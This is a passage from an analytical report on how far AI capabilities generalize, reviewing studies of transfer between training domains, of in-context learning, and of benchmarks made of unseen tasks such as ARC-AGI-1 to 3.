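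In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. They trained each copy of the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model, which never sees the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so only the reward model could score them. They then tested every copy in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length).

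| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat raised the mathematics score by 7.6 points, and training on mathematics with a verifier raised it by 8.2. By the formula at the start of this section, 93 percent of the gain transferred. In the other direction, training on mathematics with a verifier raised the conversation score by 25.6 points out of a possible 56.9, or 45 percent.

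The table also shows that replacing the verifier with a reward model improved conversation most when the prompts were real chat requests. The gain was smaller with questions from many subjects. With mathematics prompts, the change made little difference, since there is little reason to prefer one correct solution over another. An earlier model trained with a verifier scored only 30.3 on conversation, even though it trained on 46 times as many questions.

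Yin and colleagues checked for hidden overlap between chat and mathematics and found that only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. After chat training, reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6 percent of answers to 20.0 percent, while correct solutions in the wrong format were rare throughout, so better formatting did not explain the gain. A second judge model gave lower conversation scores but ranked the copies it rated in the same order. A larger Qwen model showed the same lopsided pattern.

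The programming scores are harder to trust. Before training, the larger Qwen model scored 32.9 percent on HumanEval and the smaller one 58.5 percent, which is unlikely to reflect their real abilities. On another programming test, the larger model's score rose from 9.8 to 43.1 percent when the experimenters fixed only the line breaks in its answers. Part of the apparent transfer from mathematics to programming probably came from learning to give answers in a usable form.

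The reward model is another possible source of overlap. People tend to prefer correct answers, so a reward model trained on their preferences has probably learned something about correctness, as the researchers acknowledge. Chat training may therefore have taught careful reasoning through its reward, even though few of its prompts called for mathematics. If so, the result is useful to developers but does not show that conversational skill transfers to mathematics.

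The starting model also matters. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat training raised the mathematics score from 43.6 to 47.2, and mathematics training raised it to 46.8. Chat training therefore helped as much as mathematics training, but both gains were small. Even with Qwen, 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics. A model can't learn much new mathematics from so few chat prompts, so the training more likely helped it use what it had learned in pretraining. Studies of how performance scales would have to test whether reinforcement learning can take a model past what it could already do given enough attempts.

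### Guaranteed scores in another domain

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) measured transfer between every pair of four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and writing SQL database queries. They aimed to establish, with 95 percent confidence, a minimum accuracy for each trained model on new questions.

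Within the training domain, the guarantee depends on how compactly one can describe what the model learned. The idea is that a small change to a model has no room to store the answers to many thousands of training questions, so if the changed model does well on them, it must have learned something more general. If the change takes $C$ bits to write down and the training set has $m$ questions, the main part of the penalty is about

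$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

To make $C$ small, the researchers first trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a second copy to match it while letting only 3,984 numbers change, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The change for mathematics took up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 problems in the training set, the penalty is about 7.7 percentage points. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was between 6 and 11 points below the measured accuracy, but always above the original model's accuracy.

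This guarantee covers only new questions from the training domain. For any other domain, the researchers needed a sample of questions with known answers from that domain, and the calculation is then simpler:

$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

Here $m'$ is the number of test questions, $n$ is the number of answers the model gives to each, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee in a new domain is an ordinary test score minus a margin for chance variation. With 4,096 questions, 64 answers to each and $\delta = 0.05$, that margin is 2.4 points.

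Training on mathematics transferred best to other domains. A model trained only on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, the largest improvement for any pair of training and test domains, and it also improved in programming and SQL. General knowledge improved after training on any of the other domains. Mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on others, and none of them helped much. After training on SQL, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4.0 points below the original model's accuracy, but 2.4 of those points are the margin for luck, so the measured loss was about 1.6 points. SQL was the most isolated domain, and no model trained on another domain had a guaranteed accuracy as high as 13 percent on it.

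The gain of 25.9 points may come partly from the answer format. Both the mathematics and the general-knowledge tests counted an answer only if the model put it in a marked box, so a model that learned to do this in mathematics would score higher on general knowledge without knowing anything more. Zhu and colleagues removed the mathematics questions from one of the collections in their general-knowledge set, but other collections, such as MMLU, also contain some. Less than a kilobyte of changes, all learned from mathematics problems, cannot hold many facts about medicine or law, so the original model must have known most of the answers already. Training probably transferred some mixture of the answer format and a habit of working through a question before answering.

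### Why transfer is lopsided

Transfer can be stronger in one direction when one domain includes the skills of another. Writing a good legal argument, for example, requires writing clear sentences, along with many other skills. Michaud and colleagues found this kind of dependence in small networks, where training on four simple tasks made a harder one learnable. Zhu and colleagues explain their results similarly. They suggest, without having tested it, that mathematics teaches widely useful habits of reasoning, and that other domains do not teach the precision with symbols that mathematics requires.

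Domains also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. If a model scores 4 percent in conversation and 72 percent in mathematics before training, the same improvement in its behavior can add many more points to the conversation score. Almost any training will seem to transfer easily to a domain where the original model scores low because it answers in the wrong form.

Training also improves only what the reward measures. A verifier that checks only the final answer scores a helpful explanation and a confusing one the same if both reach the same answer. This limitation explains much of the lopsidedness Yin and colleagues found, and it has little to do with how mathematics and conversation are related.

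For these reasons, it is risky to call any one domain the best to train on in general. Mathematics was the best source when it was compared with programming, general knowledge and SQL, and when only final answers were rewarded. With a reward model, training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, and it improved conversation far more.

### Domains nobody tested

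A positive result shows that the model learned something in one domain that it could use in the other, but it doesn't show what the model learned. If the model learned a way of formatting answers, transfer will stop at the first domain that requires a different format, whereas a habit of checking its own work may transfer much further. Experiments that separate these possibilities are more informative than those that report only a higher score, so we learn more from Yin and colleagues' count of reasoning errors than from their programming results.

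Zhu and colleagues found improvement in nine of their twelve pairs, but the pairs come from only four domains, which the researchers chose because a program can check the answers. This result doesn't mean that a thirteenth pair has a 75 percent chance of success, especially if it involves a kind of task that no program can grade. The researchers' mathematical guarantee for a new domain also requires test questions from that domain. Jobs differ from all of these tests in further ways, and gains on tests often shrink in the workplace.

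Almost all the language-model studies start with a model pretrained on much of the web, then change it slightly with a short period of further training. When training on mathematics improves answers to medical questions, the improvement is therefore largely due to pretraining. This is good evidence that the pretrained model was broader than its first test scores suggested, but much weaker evidence that the training method could produce skill in a subject that pretraining had left out. A line of models would need training that can do this in order to keep generalizing.

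A more informative experiment would remove a subject from the pretraining data, train two models to equal scores on everything else, and compare how much practice each needs in the missing subject. The effective-data measure suits this experiment because it counts how much less practice a model needs, rather than how many points it gains. Hernandez and colleagues came close, with Python as the missing subject, but their data may have contained traces of it, and their models were tiny by current standards. For a leading model, the experiment would require repeating the most expensive stage of training, after finding and removing every trace of a subject from trillions of words.

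## Evidence from learning within the prompt

Retraining a leading model with one subject removed from its training data would be extremely expensive, but anyone can put something unfamiliar in a finished model's prompt. If the model can then do a task it could not do before, the prompt must have made the difference, because the weights did not change. This in-context learning may be what a system needs to keep generalizing, or the prompt may only have helped the model recognize a task it had already learned in pretraining. A model that can only recognize tasks in this way is limited to what its training data covered.

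### What GPT-3 seemed to show

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), which introduced GPT-3, made in-context learning famous. The researchers tested the model without training it separately for any of the tasks. They gave it an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), or with as many examples as the prompt could hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). GPT-3 could often unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing it defined once.

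Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores as the models grew from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be better at learning from their prompts. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the much smaller GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. Several participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) expected still larger models to learn more advanced skills from a few examples.

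The gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores is better evidence than the few-shot score alone, because it subtracts what the model could do without examples. But examples can raise a score without teaching the task. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with many. One trivia question seldom contains the answer to another, so the examples must mostly have helped GPT-3 use facts it already had. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from its training.

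### Changing the labels

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and asks for the label of another review. A model that learned to judge reviews in pretraining only has to recognize the task. Experimenters can change the labels to test whether the model also learns from the examples.

| Labels on the examples | If the model only recognizes the task | If the model learns from the labels |
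|---|---|---|
| Correct | High score | High score |
| Random | High score | About 50% |
| Reversed | High score | Far below 50% |
| Meaningless ("foo" and "bar") | About 50% | High score |

(The scoring uses the ordinary labels except in the last row, where "foo" and "bar" replace them.)

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried random labels on up to 26 datasets. They used six language models, including GPT-3, each in two ways, and report the results as 12 models. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every case. Labels that were always wrong also preserved most of the benefit of having examples, although one model lost nearly 10 points on classification.

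Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually reduced scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. So the examples helped mainly by showing what sort of text and answer to expect, which supports the view that the models were recognizing tasks.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested whether models would follow the example labels when all of them were reversed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-3, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it had mostly adopted the reversed meanings. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 dropped to about chance but not below it. Min and colleagues were therefore right about the models they had, but their conclusion did not hold for later ones.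 *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversed labels usually made models do significantly worse, provided they could do the task at all.

When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models again lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored about the same as guessing, while the 540-billion-weight version scored well above that.

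Meaningless labels are a better test than reversed ones, because a model that is good at learning from examples can still fail to follow reversed labels. Google had fine-tuned some versions of PaLM to follow instructions, and these versions did better with "foo" and "bar" than the originals. But they never scored below chance with reversed labels, whereas an original PaLM model scored as low as 31 percent. Fine-tuning had apparently made the models stick to the ordinary meaning of a word like "positive".

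Success with meaningless labels still requires only a little learning. The model has to learn that "foo" goes with bad reviews, but it could already tell good reviews from bad ones. In a harder test from the same study, the prompt contained lists of numbers labeled by a hidden mathematical rule, and large enough models could learn this too. No one can say how new such a task was to a model trained on much of the web.

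### A model that has seen only regression problems

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a small model from scratch on tasks they generate themselves. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and trained them only on numbers.

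Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An input $x$ is another list of eight numbers. To get the answer $y$, one multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the products, and adds a little random noise:

$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

The prompt contains up to 16 inputs with answers, all from the same task. The transformer is not given $w$ and has to predict the answer for each new input from the earlier examples. Its training data covered only $M$ different tasks, but the inputs and noise were always new. It was then tested on tasks that were not in the training data.

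There are two ideal ways to make these predictions. One is to memorize all $M$ training tasks and check how well each fits the prompt. This predictor estimates $w$ as a weighted average of the memorized tasks $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$:

$$\hat w_{\text{memorize}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-E_1/2\sigma^2} + \dots + e^{-E_M/2\sigma^2}}$$

$E_i$ is the sum of the squared differences between the answers in the prompt and the answers that task $i$ predicts. The noise variance, $\sigma^2$, was 0.25. A memorized task gets a large weight $p_i$ if its predictions are close to the answers shown.

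The other predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates $w$ directly from the prompt and needs no stored tasks:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here $X$ is a table of the inputs in the prompt, $y$ is the list of their answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task is a single number $w$, the memorized tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, and the prompt comes from a new task, $w = 5$. Given one example, $x = 1$, $y = 5$, the memorizing predictor puts almost all the weight on the closer task and estimates 3, while ridge regression estimates $5/(1 + 0.25) = 4$. After four such examples, the ridge estimate rises to $20/4.25$, or about 4.7, but the memorizing predictor still estimates 3 because its estimate can't go beyond the tasks it has stored.

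The memorizing predictor is the best possible one for the training tasks, and training pushes the transformer toward it. One would therefore expect the transformer to memorize, however many tasks there are. With few tasks, it did:

| Number of training tasks | Behavior of the transformer | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Close to the memorizing predictor; poor on new tasks | Moves it toward memorizing |
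| About 64 to 16,384 | Between the two predictors | Moves it toward memorizing |
| 32,768 and above | Close to ridge regression; near the best possible on new tasks | Moves it toward ridge regression |

The threshold lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Raventós and colleagues found it by increasing the amount of training on a fixed set of tasks. Below the threshold, more training made the transformer more specialized. Above it, more training made the transformer better at tasks it had never seen, even though memorizing its training tasks would have given a lower loss on them.

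The threshold depends on the model. A smaller transformer switched between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorize. Increasing the length of $w$ from 8 to 16 and then 32 only about doubled the threshold each time, although the range of possible tasks grew far faster. A transformer can therefore find a method that works for every task without training on anything close to all of them.

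This is the clearest demonstration that a system can learn a new task from its prompt. It also shows that the variety of training tasks can matter more than the amount of training, as it did for the Procgen agents that had to practice on thousands of game levels. But the new tasks were all linear regression problems with hidden numbers drawn from the same distribution as in training, so this is local generalization on Chollet's ladder.

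### Functions from outside the training families

A model with broader in-context learning should also handle a new type of function. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained small transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given a few points from a line or a wave, a transformer trained on both identified the family from the prompt and predicted other points well, with about the same accuracy as a transformer trained only on that family.

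The researchers then added a line and a wave together, which gives a wave that climbs or falls. The transformer had been trained on both lines and waves, but its predictions for the sum were erratic unless one contributed much more than the other. It could handle waves with fairly rare frequencies, but it failed at extreme frequencies that were almost absent from training. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 in a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

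Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how much the pretraining data covers than on any basic ability to generalize. Their experiment supports this for the models they trained, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, because training on only two families of functions puts little pressure on a transformer to learn how to combine families. Raventós and colleagues' transformer also failed on new tasks when it had trained on only a few tasks. Nobody knows whether there is a similar threshold for the number of families, or whether web text contains enough of them to pass it.

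### When memorizing wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a balance between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but it requires storing all of them. The general method is less accurate on those tasks but much simpler, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. The researchers express the balance as

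$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the average losses of the memorizing and general predictors on the training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement them. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the results. The model behaves more like the memorizing predictor when $\eta$ is positive and more like the general one when $\eta$ is negative.

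Adding training tasks increases $K_M$, which favors the general method, while training for longer increases $N$, which favors memorizing. The formula therefore predicts that a model with a moderate number of training tasks will generalize early in training but lose that ability later, even as its training loss keeps improving. Experiments with regression and two other kinds of task confirmed this. The fitted formula also predicted the models' outputs very accurately in conditions left out of the fit, though in three classification settings the researchers first had to adjust a complexity estimate by hand.

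Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. They found that even models with many training tasks were approaching the memorizing predictor faster than they were approaching ridge regression. They argue that with enough training, such models would probably begin to memorize too. Raventós and colleagues, however, had trained their smaller transformer four times as long without seeing the threshold move. The two positions may differ little in practice, because the formula implies that the time before a model switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks and could become practically infinite.

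An observer cannot assume that a later version of a model will learn from its prompt as well as an earlier one did. Size is not a reliable sign of how well a model will do this either. Wider networks memorized more when the number of tasks was held fixed, but the larger language models in the label experiments relied less on what they had memorized, perhaps because web text is too varied for even the largest to store in full.

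### An agent that adapts by trying things

Unlike these models, which all received ready-made examples, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent has to find out for itself how a task works. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind trained it in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that agents DeepMind trained in an earlier version of XLand could handle a wide range of new tasks. The newer version added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together.

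The agent often does not know some of these rules, so it has to experiment. It gets several tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every try, but the agent keeps its memory of earlier ones. Its weights stay fixed during testing, so any improvement between tries has to come from that memory.

The agent improved with more tries on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. DeepMind also compared it with people on 30 tasks its researchers designed by hand. Both improved with repeated tries, and the agent improved at least as quickly as the people. The comparison of final scores is less reliable because the human players complained of lag.

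The agent's failures resemble those of the transformer that could not add a line to a wave. In one hand-designed task, which people could solve, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in the agent's training, and it never learned to handle the task. But agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks generally did better on new ones than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network.

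The Adaptive Agent shows that a system can learn quickly and still be narrow. Its world contains an enormous number of tasks, but they all combine the same kinds of objects, goals and rules.

### Learning new rules from documents

Language models process a much wider variety of material, so the most relevant tests for them use unfamiliar subjects explained in text. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 sets of documents containing information that models were unlikely to have learned in pretraining. Some experts invented the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others altered real facts or used very specialized sources. Each set took about 20 hours to prepare, and the sets include 1,899 tasks in total.

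When the researchers removed the documents, the model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. This is strong evidence that success depends on the documents rather than on what a model remembers. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

These numbers understate how well models learn in context. An answer has to meet every requirement on a checklist, and a task has 16.6 requirements on average. If a model met each one 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Some failures also have causes other than a failure to learn. About 35 percent of GPT-5.1's unsuccessful answers broke a formatting instruction, often along with other mistakes. More than half ignored something in the documents, and more than 60 percent misapplied something.

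Dou and colleagues conclude that working out rules from data is harder for models than applying rules stated in the text, but the evidence that discovering rules is the main difficulty is weak. Models solved about 12 percent of tasks in the category that requires discovering rules, roughly 6 points less than in the others. But that category also includes simulated environments, and its documents are longer on average; longer documents lowered scores throughout the test. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks based on experimental data, which is higher than its overall score.

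Later work has not found an easy fix. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods for helping models use the documents, and they did little better than putting all the documents in the prompt. It also traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to the task or its documents, mostly to explicit statements, so many failures may come from overlooking a stated requirement. *CLBench-V* (2026), a version with images, charts and maps, tries to separate the causes of failure by testing whether a model can find information, apply it, and learn new knowledge from it.

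By June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed a score of 20.5 percent for MiniMax M3, an open model. That is close to the earlier results, but one score is not enough to tell whether the ability has stopped improving. The ten models in the original test are also well behind today's best.

### Measuring what the prompt added

To interpret a model's success on an unfamiliar task, an observer needs to know how the model would have done without the material in the prompt. Brown and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-3, but their examples could raise a score just by helping the model recognize a task it had already learned. The comparison is much more informative when the answer depends on something the model could not have learned in training, such as an arbitrary label or an invented law. The best control is to give the model the same questions without the material that determines the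 answers, and then with that material changed so that the correct answers change too. A model that learns from the prompt should fail when the material is missing and give the new answers when it is changed.

Systems with similar scores can differ in how much they gain from experience. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems sequences of related tasks and reports both their average score and how much they gained from earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly equal scores, 0.196 and 0.189, but their gains were 0.241 and 0.189. With only 301 tasks in six sequences, the difference in gains could easily be due to the choice of tasks. Epoch AI gives models eight practice rounds of a card game before two scored rounds and measures how much they gain from the practice.

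A large gain shows that a system can learn, but not how wide a range of tasks it can learn. Raventós and colleagues' transformer can learn any of an unlimited number of regression tasks from 16 examples, but it can do nothing else. To find the limits of such a system, a tester has to make the new tasks less and less like the training tasks and see where the gain disappears. This is straightforward when the experimenter chose the training tasks. But outsiders usually don't know what a language model was trained on, so they can only guess how different a new task is from anything in its training.

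A system that learns nothing from its prompt is easier to judge, provided it could read the material and had a reason to use it. It needs retraining for every new kind of task, so the trained model is narrow. Its training method may still be broad, as AlphaZero's was.

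## Tests made of tasks the system cannot have seen

Outsiders may not know what a model was trained on, but they can choose test tasks that are unlikely to be in the training data. Some testers alter familiar problems so that a remembered answer is wrong. Others write new problems after the model's training has ended, or keep their problems secret. Still others invent puzzles that require so little prior knowledge that knowing many facts doesn't help.

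All of these methods can make the exact task new, but the developer may still have trained the model on thousands of similar tasks. Most arguments about these tests are about how much similarity is too much.

### Familiar problems with a change

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of tasks that language models already did well. One task was adding two-digit numbers. In base 9, a column carries over when it reaches nine rather than ten, so 35 + 47 makes 83 instead of 82. A system that has learned the general procedure should add correctly in both bases. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 but made many more mistakes in base 9.

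*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores tended to fall when the numbers changed. A harder version added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five, and scores fell by up to 65 percent.

Both studies suggested that the models were partly reciting, but neither could show that they were only reciting, because people also make more mistakes in base 9, which they have practiced less than base 10. The results also no longer hold for current models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. These models add in base 9 without trouble and usually ignore the small kiwis.

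An altered problem is most useful when the tester reports scores on both it and the original, since the original shows how hard the problem is without the change. Altered problems don't stay novel for long, though, because once researchers publish a method for altering problems, a developer can use it to generate a million training examples.

### A puzzle solver that fails on a solved puzzle

New cases can also be too similar to the old ones to reveal anything. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random starting boards and had a conventional program solve each one. He then encoded each board and its solution as a string, using 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square,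 and a period to mark the end. The model learned to predict the next symbol, and so the next move.

Bhatia then gave the model 3,000 random boards. On 2,996 it played exactly the teacher's moves, and on two others it found a different solution. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had trained on a million.

Next he gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to print the period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

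The cause is how Bhatia chose the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million probably contains none. The training data included plenty of final moves, since every solution ends with one, but only at the end of long solutions, never as the first move.

The 3,000 test boards were new in the literal sense, but the model's near-perfect score on them did not predict its failure on the two boards that a child could solve. Novelty is also different from difficulty. Choosing ever harder boards would have been the wrong way to look for the model's limits, because it failed on easy ones. This was a tiny model trained on a single kind of data, so its failure does not indicate how often leading models fail. It does show why a test of unseen tasks has to differ in kind from the training data.

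### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to differ in kind from anything a developer would have prepared for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch or contain one another.

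According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), this was supposed to defeat memorization because each puzzle has its own rule, which makes a stored answer useless, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded in 2024, runs the tests and an annual competition.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, from ARC Prize, reports that language models' scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing power. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, so it had seen the format, but the test puzzles were not public.

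The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 was a different version. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cites the foundation's results, in which this version scored 41 to 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how long it reasoned, and no more than 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a new set in the same format. The new puzzles require several steps or several rules at once, and take a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. The post presents the result as clear evidence that leading models were far below human-level general intelligence.

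That was a fair description of o3, since what it had learned evidently did not generalize even to harder puzzles of the same type. But it was a poor basis for predicting how o3's successors would perform. One of them, GPT-5.6, had scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

Scores rose just as fast in the competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03 percent in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25 percent and that four teams passed 85 percent.

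The 2025 winners used a model with 4 billion weights, which they trained on artificial puzzles and then trained a little more during the test. One of the top systems of 2026 used a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion weights. In that system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), several agents each write a program that might transform the grids correctly and test it on the examples. Another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to a combination of many choices rather than one new idea.

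### How ARC stopped being unfamiliar

A high ARC score does not prove breadth, because systems that can do nothing else also earn respectable scores. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It scored 44 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, within the range of the released o3, which could also write software and discuss law. The comparison somewhat favors the small network, since o3 was tested on private puzzles, which are harder. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, wrote a program that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, without a neural network. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

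The foundation itself came to doubt what the leading models' scores meant. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a shortcut the foundation had not planned for. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent puzzles like ARC's, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is always close to something the model has practiced. The foundation believes this happened, whether by accident or on purpose.

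Its evidence is a slip by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's color code. The model had certainly been exposed to ARC before. But the code appears in public files and many discussions of the puzzles, so the slip doesn't show whether the model had only read about ARC or had practiced on a huge number of imitation puzzles.

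### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make such practice harder. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can press a few keys, undo a move, or click a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both at half the combined length of two separate programs. This practical check is related to the program-length measures in Chollet's formula for intelligence. The designers published only 25 games, as a demonstration, and deliberately gave the 110 private games different mechanics.

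Scores depend on how efficiently a player learns. If people need $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the system's credit for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for systems that do better than people. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5, and a system finishes the first three using twice as many actions as people do. It gets a quarter of the credit for each, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 percent, although it finished more than half the levels. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not mean that a system learned nothing.

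The human standard also needs careful interpretation. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two out of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

At launch, the best model scored half a percent. The table shows later scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, with two versions of the harness (the software around the model).

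| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness (%) | Harness that preserves reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | About 30 (estimate) |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

(The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a scorecard note that the forum commenter intenex quoted.)

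The winning entry in the offline competition scored 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. Leaks cannot account for this result, because the competition's games never leave the foundation's control. The foundation does have to send the semi-private games through AI companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep them, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some could leak over time.

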